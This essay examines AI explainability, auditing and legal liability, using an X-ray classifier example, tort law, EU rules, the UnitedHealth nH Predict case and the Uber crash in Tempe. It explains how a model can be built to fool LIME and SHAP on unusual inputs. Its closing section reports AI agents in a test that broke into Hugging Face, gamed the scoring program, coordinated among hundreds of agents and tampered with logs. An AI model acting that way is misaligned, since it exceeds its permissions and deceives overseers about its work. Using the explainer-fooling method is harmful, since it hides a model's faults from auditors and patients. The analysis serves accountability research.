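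Bordt and colleagues say that people want explanations so that they can trust a decision, contest it or get a better one next time, and that an explanation serves these purposes only if it is true. But they argue that a complicated model has no single true reason for an output, so the provider can pick among many defensible explanations. On a standard credit dataset with 20 features, they found more than 100 different counterfactual explanations for each person. On diabetes data, two kinds of model agreed on 94 per cent of their predictions, yet SHAP produced a different explanation for each model on a patient for whom their predictions agreed.

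The provider has four things to choose: the method, its settings, the reference data and the model itself. A company that wanted to hide the marker fault from the healthy patient could use any of them without reporting a single false number:

| Choice | What the company could do |
|---|---|
| Method | Show gradients, which are nearly as large for clouding (0.3) as for the marker (0.4), and not a counterfactual, which would name only the marker |
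| Settings | Run LIME with patches so large that the marker shares one with part of a lung |
| Reference data | Compare her with patients at her own hospital, who all have markers, so that the marker gets 0 |
| Model | If a scanner code always accompanies the marker, train several versions and release one that relies on the code |

Engineers who honestly disagree about explanation methods face the same choices, but they have no stake in the answer. When the person choosing the method does have a stake, the patient cannot tell whether they chose it honestly or because its answer suited them.

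A dishonest developer can go further and build the model to deceive the method. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, showed that a biased model can be made to look harmless to both. Bordt and colleagues point to a weakness that makes such deception possible. Many explanation methods run the model on inputs unlike any real case, and a developer can change what the model does there without affecting any real decision:

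$$f'(x)=\begin{cases}f(x) & \text{if } x \text{ looks like a real X-ray}\\ g(x) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Suppose *f* is the original classifier, with a weight of 0.4 on the marker. No real X-ray has grey patches, so when LIME greys out patches of the healthy patient's image, the program switches to *g*. The developer wrote *g* to return 0.6 if the lungs are visible and 0.3 if they are greyed out. LIME then gives the lungs +0.3 and the marker 0. The marker still causes the patient's false report, but the explanation attributes it to her lungs.

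An investigator who covered the marker with a grey square would be misled in the same way. She would have to replace the marker with realistic tissue, or take a new X-ray without one, to see the score fall to 0.2.

### Taking the choice away from the provider

Bordt and colleagues say an outside examiner should ignore the company's explanations and test the model herself. Even to check whether an explanation matches the model, she must be able to run the model on cases she chooses. Once she can do that, they argue, the explanation is redundant.

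An explanation is redundant only if it comes from the company. The examiner may well run LIME or search for counterfactuals herself, and Bordt and colleagues accept that her tests may resemble explanation methods, as long as she designs and runs them. This also weakens their claim about true reasons, because the danger comes from letting the company choose the question. "Why did the classifier report pneumonia?" may have many defensible answers, but the examiner can ask whether it would have done so without the marker, and that question has only one answer.

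Independent testing costs money. The examiner needs suitable images, some idea of what to look for and perhaps thousands of runs, as Bilodeau and colleagues' watermark example suggests. A company that knows it is being tested may also cheat. *Unfooling perturbation-based post hoc explainers* examines how an auditor can know that an organisation is complying faithfully, and both it and *SHLIME* (2025) propose defences. A simpler precaution is to test with ordinary X-rays mixed into the hospital's daily work, so that the program has no unusual inputs to detect.

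With the source code and training data, the examiner could find a rule like the one that switches to *g*, retrain the classifier and look for markers in the images. Companies will resist this level of access most, since it exposes their trade secrets and mistakes. They would also keep some discretion. If a company has found a network design that works well on its own data, an examiner will struggle to argue that it should have chosen another, even if that design produces explanations that suit the company.

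Regulators could instead fix the method, its settings and the reference data in advance. Everyone would receive the same kind of explanation, and a company could not compare the healthy patient only with other people who have markers. But the company could still choose the model, knowing exactly which method would be used to explain it. A fixed comparison may also suit some cases badly, and often no neutral one exists.

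Companies may also break such rules unintentionally. In *Beyond SHAP and Anchors* (2025), participants asked to design explanations for ordinary users struggled to write good ones and to comply with the policies they were given. More specific guidance made little difference. The paper suggests that participants failed to imagine what people without technical knowledge need. A rule that prescribed a calculation would be easier to follow than one that required a helpful explanation, but the patient might not understand the result.

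The most drastic response is to forbid opaque models where the stakes are high and require models that people can read directly. Lima and colleagues prefer readable models partly because developers have to confront how the model works while building it. In the invented classifier, the weight of 0.4 appears in the formula, and the company cannot hide it by choosing a particular baseline.

Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate but know of no research that tests this between parties with opposed interests. They also warn that a ban could hold back innovation. The X-ray formula is readable only because *L* and *M* already stand for clouding and a marker, and in practice something has to extract these from the pixels. If another network does it, that step is opaque, and if a radiologist does it, the hospital has to pay for her time. A company could also give the marker's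 column an innocent name, such as "image quality", so somebody would have to check what each feature measures.

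## What courts and accident investigators rely on

A court can make a company disclose information it would rather keep private, but judges usually order only evidence relevant to the claim. What the company has to reveal therefore depends on what the injured person has to prove. If the healthy patient sues over her reaction to the antibiotics, she will probably allege negligence, a defective product or both.

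### Negligence and defective products

Negligence is conduct that falls below the standard of care the law requires. The patient has to show that someone owed her a duty of care, breached it and injured her as a result. She could bring this claim against the company, the hospital or the radiologist, and the court would compare what each did with what a reasonable person in the same position would have done.

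Some American courts use a formula from a 1947 opinion by Judge Learned Hand. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

$$B<P\times L$$

*B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it and *L* the size of the loss. Suppose cropping the markers would have cost £20,000 and eliminated the risk. If a reasonable developer would have estimated a 10 per cent chance of injuries worth £500,000, the company was negligent, because the expected loss of £50,000 exceeds the cost of cropping. At a 1 per cent chance, the expected loss would be only £5,000 and the company would not have been negligent. Explaining the trained classifier cannot establish *P*, because *P* is what a developer could reasonably have estimated before anyone was hurt.

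Under product liability, a maker can be liable however careful it was. A patient suing over a classifier has to show that it was defective and that the defect injured her. In practice, this claim can overlap with a negligence claim. In many American states, someone who alleges a defective design has to show that a reasonable alternative design would have avoided the harm, which raises many of the same questions about what the developers could have done.

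| | Negligence | Product liability |
|---|---|---|
| Fault | A flaw that reasonable care would have prevented or caught | A flaw that makes the product less safe than the law requires |
| Failure | The false report, as a step between the careless act and the injury | The false report, as a step between the defect and the injury |
| Causation | The careless act led to the injury | The defect led to the injury |
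| Usual defendants | Anyone who owed the patient a duty of care | The maker, and sometimes the importer or seller |

The false report alone proves neither claim, because even careful doctors make mistakes and the law does not require a diagnostic product to be right about every patient.

A claim can also fail for lack of causation, even when the fault is obvious. The classifier would have reported pneumonia in the patient with old scars even without the marker, so the company could admit the marker fault and argue that it made no difference in her case. She would then have to show that mistaking scars for pneumonia was itself a defect, or that a careful developer would have prevented it.

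Lawyers disagree about how much trouble opaque models will cause. In *Untangling AI Liability* (abstract reprinted on LexBlog), Abraham and Sharkey argue that existing principles of tort law, the law of civil wrongs, can resolve many of the problems that have discouraged other scholars. The scar example partly supports them, since courts have long dealt with injuries that had two possible causes. But someone still has to find out what the classifier would have reported without the marker.

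### Matching explanations to a claim

Fraser, Simcock and Snoswell (2022), in *AI Opacity and Explainability in Tort Litigation*, argue that an explanation used in a lawsuit should fit the particular facts the claimant has to prove. Dela Cruz (2022), in *ACM FAccT 2022*, says the three aim to hold both developers and buyers of AI systems accountable when their failure to take appropriate care causes harm.

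Australia's consumer regulator sued Trivago, a hotel comparison site whose advertising suggested that it would help people find the cheapest rates. In 2020 the Federal Court found that Trivago had misled consumers, because its ranking algorithm gave great weight to how much each booking site paid per click. In about two thirds of listings, the top offer was more expensive than another available for the same hotel. Computer scientists gave expert evidence on how much each input influenced the ranking.

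Misleading conduct is a fairly easy claim to support with an explanation, since the court only has to compare what the company told people with how its system behaved. Negligence and product liability need more. For the X-ray classifier, the methods might be matched to the claims like this:

| What someone has to prove | Explanation that could help | What other evidence has to show |
|---|---|---|
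| The company misled the hospital by advertising that the classifier reads lungs | The average score with and without the marker | What the company promised and whether the hospital relied on it |
| The developers were careless | The same calculation, as a test they could have run before release | What they knew, what others in the field did and what cropping would have cost |
| The classifier was defective | The same calculation, or the error rate among healthy patients with markers | How much safety patients were entitled to expect |
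| The defect caused the false report | A second run on the patient's image with the marker realistically removed | That the report led to the prescription and the drug to her reaction |

In a negligence claim, an explanation method can be evidence even if the developers never used it. If an engineer could have computed the two average scores in an afternoon from images the company already had, a court may well conclude that a careful company would have computed them. This argument is weaker if nobody at the time had reason to think of markers.

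Heatmaps and attributions are riskier evidence than the result of rerunning the system without the marker, because the company's expert can choose an attribution method or baseline that hides the marker's effect.

Route Fifty's *When self-driving cars crash, who's responsible?* (2022) notes that courts already have procedures for balancing trade secrets against disclosure, and predicts that opaque neural networks will be the greater challenge. A judge can order a company to hand over millions of weights, but the plaintiff's lawyer may still not understand how the system reached its decision.

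### Presumptions in place of explanations

A law can decide who loses when nobody can explain the model. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) does this for defective products. It replaces rules from 1985 and expressly counts software as a product. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it will apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Member states have until that date to write it into national law, and the old rules will still cover products sold earlier.

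The claimant must still prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Chambers' *Defective by design* notes that this has often been hard because manufacturers typically know far more about their products than the people injured by them. Under the directive, a claimant who presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence it holds. The court must keep the order proportionate and protect trade secrets, but it can require the company to present the evidence in a form people can understand.

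The court must then presume some of what she would otherwise have to prove:

- It presumes a defect if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage.
- It presumes causation if the product is defective and the damage is of a kind typically consistent with that defect.
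- It presumes a defect, causation or both if proof remains excessively difficult despite disclosure, particularly because of technical complexity, and the claimant shows that what she alleges is likely.

The last rule matters most for learned models. The directive's preamble adds that someone suing over an AI system can show that proof is excessively difficult without having to explain the system's characteristics.

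Suppose the company discloses all its files, but the patient's expert cannot make sense of them. Suppose also that hospital records show the classifier reported pneumonia in all 30 healthy patients X-rayed at her hospital that month and in none of 300 at another hospital. A court could reasonably find that the classifier is probably defective, even if the patient did not know that the marker exists.

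The company can rebut a presumption, for example by showing that a clerk mixed up two patients' images. So the company would have to explain what happened, which is sensible because it has the model, the images and the engineers. But the court would still need an independent examiner to check the company's explanation.

The company has another defence if the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless national law removes that defence. It is not enough that the company's own developers did not know about the defect. A company that sells the marker classifier in 2027 will struggle to use this defence, because Zech and colleagues published their findings about pneumonia models in 2018.

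In 2022 the European Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive, which would have introduced similar disclosure orders and presumptions for negligence claims. In February 2025 it announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so if the patient sues the hospital or the radiologist for negligence, she depends on the ordinary law of her country.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that significantly affect them, covering the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to a list of uses such as hiring and credit scoring, but probably not to a diagnostic X-ray program, which is regulated as a medical device. As adopted in 2024, the Act made this right apply from 2 August 2026. The EU has since postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, and it is uncertain how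 much use people can make of the right before those duties begin.

Under California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system alleged to have caused harm may not argue as a defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The X-ray company therefore could not defend itself by arguing that the classifier learned about markers by itself. It could still argue that the classifier did not cause the injury or that nobody could have foreseen it, so the patient would still have to prove her case.

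These rules, like a company's promise to pay for any false report, can determine who must compensate the patient without determining who is to blame. A court that presumes a defect has not found that anyone behaved badly, and it may never learn why the classifier reported pneumonia.

### What UnitedHealth had to disclose

In American lawsuits, each side can demand evidence from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. Families have sued the insurer UnitedHealth, accusing it of using the nH Predict algorithm to deny care, and their lawsuit has reached this stage. It shows how closely the evidence that must be disclosed depends on the legal claim.

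The families' remaining claims are about contracts. UnitedHealth's plan documents stated that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide claims, and the families allege that the company used nH Predict instead. In March 2026 the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) granted some of their requests and refused others:

| Granted | Refused |
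|---|---|
| Documents on how nH Predict works, what its developers wanted it to achieve and whether they designed it to supplant physicians | The data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind it |
| The names of the people who designed, developed and approved it | All documents on whether the company met accepted medical standards |
| The records and members of the company's AI Review Board, as far as they concern nH Predict | Internal investigations of its other algorithms and AI tools |
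| Projected savings on post-acute care, the care patients receive after leaving hospital | The company's overall value, revenue and profits |
| Evaluation, pay and disciplinary records for the staff who recommended such care | Disciplinary records for every employee of naviHealth, the subsidiary that used nH Predict |

The court held that the source code was not relevant to the contract claims. Whether UnitedHealth had broken its promise depended on whether physicians or the algorithm made the decisions, regardless of how accurate or fair the algorithm was. In a product liability claim over the X-ray classifier, the weights and training images would be much more relevant.

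The court also ordered UnitedHealth to produce policies and training material from January 2017 onwards, to allow a comparison from before and after the company began using nH Predict in July 2019. UnitedHealth had argued that the earlier documents were irrelevant. The court cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for post-acute claims more than doubled after it started using naviHealth and nH Predict. Such a rise suggests that something changed in 2019, but does not show whether the algorithm, staff incentives or new policies were responsible. The pay and disciplinary records may help to distinguish between these causes.

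UnitedHealth denies that it uses nH Predict to make coverage decisions, and the court left that question for later. In May 2026 the court was still setting deadlines for evidence and for deciding whether the case can proceed as a class action (*Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, 2026).

### The crash in Tempe

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent American agency, investigates accidents to prevent more of them. Unlike a court, it does not assign blame or liability, and federal law forbids the use of its reports as evidence in civil suits for damages.

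On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental automated driving system struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a road where there was no crosswalk. The operator in the driver's seat, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs what the software computed from the car's own records:

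| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
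| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

These wrong classifications and predicted paths were errors inside the system. They became a failure when the car did not slow down for Herzberg. The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact but delayed braking for one second. It then sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Vasquez took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

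The NTSB traced the failure to several design faults. Whenever the software reclassified an object, it discarded the object's past positions, so it kept treating Herzberg as a new object that had not yet moved. It could not assign a pedestrian the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had added the one-second delay to keep the car from braking hard for false alarms, and expected the operator to act in the meantime. If full braking could no longer prevent a collision, the software did not brake hard to make it less severe. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking in automated mode, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other.

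None of these conclusions depends on knowing why the software mistook a woman with a bicycle for a vehicle. The NTSB considered such mistakes predictable in an experimental system and criticised Uber for having too few safeguards against them. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times, and the company trained its operators to expect pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks.

Simulations and tests supported the findings about the design. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements with its emergency braking switched on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. Uber simulated the crash with its September 2018 software, which braked more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her. Both companies had an interest in these results, and Volvo assumed its sensors worked perfectly. Thatcham Research, an outside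 organisation, drove a standard car at a moving dummy with a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed considerably, which gave Volvo's result some support. Uber's simulation is less useful for finding a particular fault, because the new software had several changes.

The investigators also found that Uber's self-driving division had no safety department and no dedicated safety manager. About five months before the crash, the division had gone from two people per car to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It had cameras pointed at its operators but rarely checked the recordings. In the few checks it made, it had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against using phones.

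Vasquez told investigators she had been attending to the tablet that controlled the system. The tablet's records showed that she had not been using it, and a streaming service's records showed that a television programme had been playing on her phone throughout the trip. She spent about a third of the trip looking down towards the phone. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

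The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause". The contributing factors it listed were Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and failure to guard against their growing complacency, along with Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

Ranking the operator's distraction as the main cause is a judgement that the counterfactuals do not require. An attentive operator, Volvo's braking system or better tracking software would each probably have prevented the crash. The report calls distraction a typical effect of automation that rarely fails, and says that people are very poor at monitoring such systems. On that evidence, the investigators could just as well have named Uber's decision to rely on a single unsupervised person as the main cause.

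Prosecutors brought criminal charges only against Vasquez. In March 2019 they concluded that they had no basis for charging Uber, which had quickly settled with Herzberg's family. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020, according to the Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, The Independent reported.

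Motor Authority repeats a claim by the broadcaster Fox 10 that prosecutors did not bring more serious charges against Vasquez because the NTSB had found her inattention to be the main cause. That finding seems an odd reason for lighter charges. Still, people evidently treat an NTSB finding as relevant to guilt, even though the agency says it does not assign blame. Elish's "moral crumple zone" describes Vasquez's position well, although she had broken a clear rule and was not simply a scapegoat.

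### Agents' recorded reasoning as evidence

In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking part in ExploitGym, a test of their cybersecurity skills. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* summarises OpenAI's first account, in which the agents acted on their own to steal the test's solutions.

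Two researchers from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety, then examined the agents' behaviour. They came to a different view of the motive in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published in August 2026. Greenblatt (2026), one of the three, says that within four hours the agents found a general way to cheat on the test, and that they then worked together for days to get the program that scored it to accept their cheating. *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, by noze, summarises the purpose of the attack as understanding how that scoring program worked.

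The right repair depends on whether the agents were trying to get the solutions or to deceive the scoring program. Storing the solutions more securely might have been enough in the first case. In the second, agents in another test might also try to deceive the scoring program, even with no solutions to steal, and the fault would lie partly in whatever taught them to pursue a score this way.

To infer a motive, the investigators could read what the agents wrote to one another and the reasoning they recorded before acting. According to noze, about 1,200 agents that were meant to stay isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and 700 took part in the attack. One agent that declined to take part wrote that another agent was probably uploading harmful datasets, and called this "malicious". Its behaviour matched its stated reason, which makes that reason more credible. But this shows only that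 one agent recognised the attack as wrong, not whether the 700 did.

Recorded reasoning is also weaker evidence than the car's records in Tempe. A model's account of its reasons can omit things that influenced it, as the experiments with hidden hints showed. These agents were also trying to deceive a scoring program, which gave them another reason to produce misleading records, and Greenblatt reports that they tried to tamper with logs. According to noze, 7 per cent of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. That would hardly change a conclusion supported by thousands of messages, but it could easily mislead someone who relied on a single striking transcript. The NTSB had a similar problem with Vasquez's account and solved it by checking the account against the tablet and streaming records. Investigators of AI agents likewise need records that the agents cannot alter.

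The Decoder reports that METR wants investigators of serious incidents to ask what "motives" drove the misbehaviour and how training and deployment produced them. Even a correct account of the agents' motive would explain the attack without identifying the original fault. To prevent another attack, engineers have to change what produced the motive.

A court doesn't need any of this to decide whether OpenAI can be sued. Under AB 316, OpenAI could not defend itself in a California court by arguing that its agents had acted on their own. Hugging Face would still have to prove the rest of its claim. For negligence, the most useful evidence would probably be about how OpenAI's staff isolated and monitored the agents.

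The investigators had limited access. According to the report's opening statement, reprinted in beSpacific (2026), they worked at OpenAI's premises for a total of six days. OpenAI could redact the report, but the investigators state that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note otherwise. A commenter on the report objected to the restrictive terms and asked for access and editorial independence like the NTSB's.

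The NTSB also depended on the company for much of its evidence, since Uber supplied the car's data and was a formal party to the investigation. But the agency has a mandate from Congress and spent 20 months on the investigation, and it could trace the causes back to Uber's decision, months before the crash, to put one operator in each car instead of two. The Hugging Face investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident, but whatever in the agents' training led them to cheat had happened before then.
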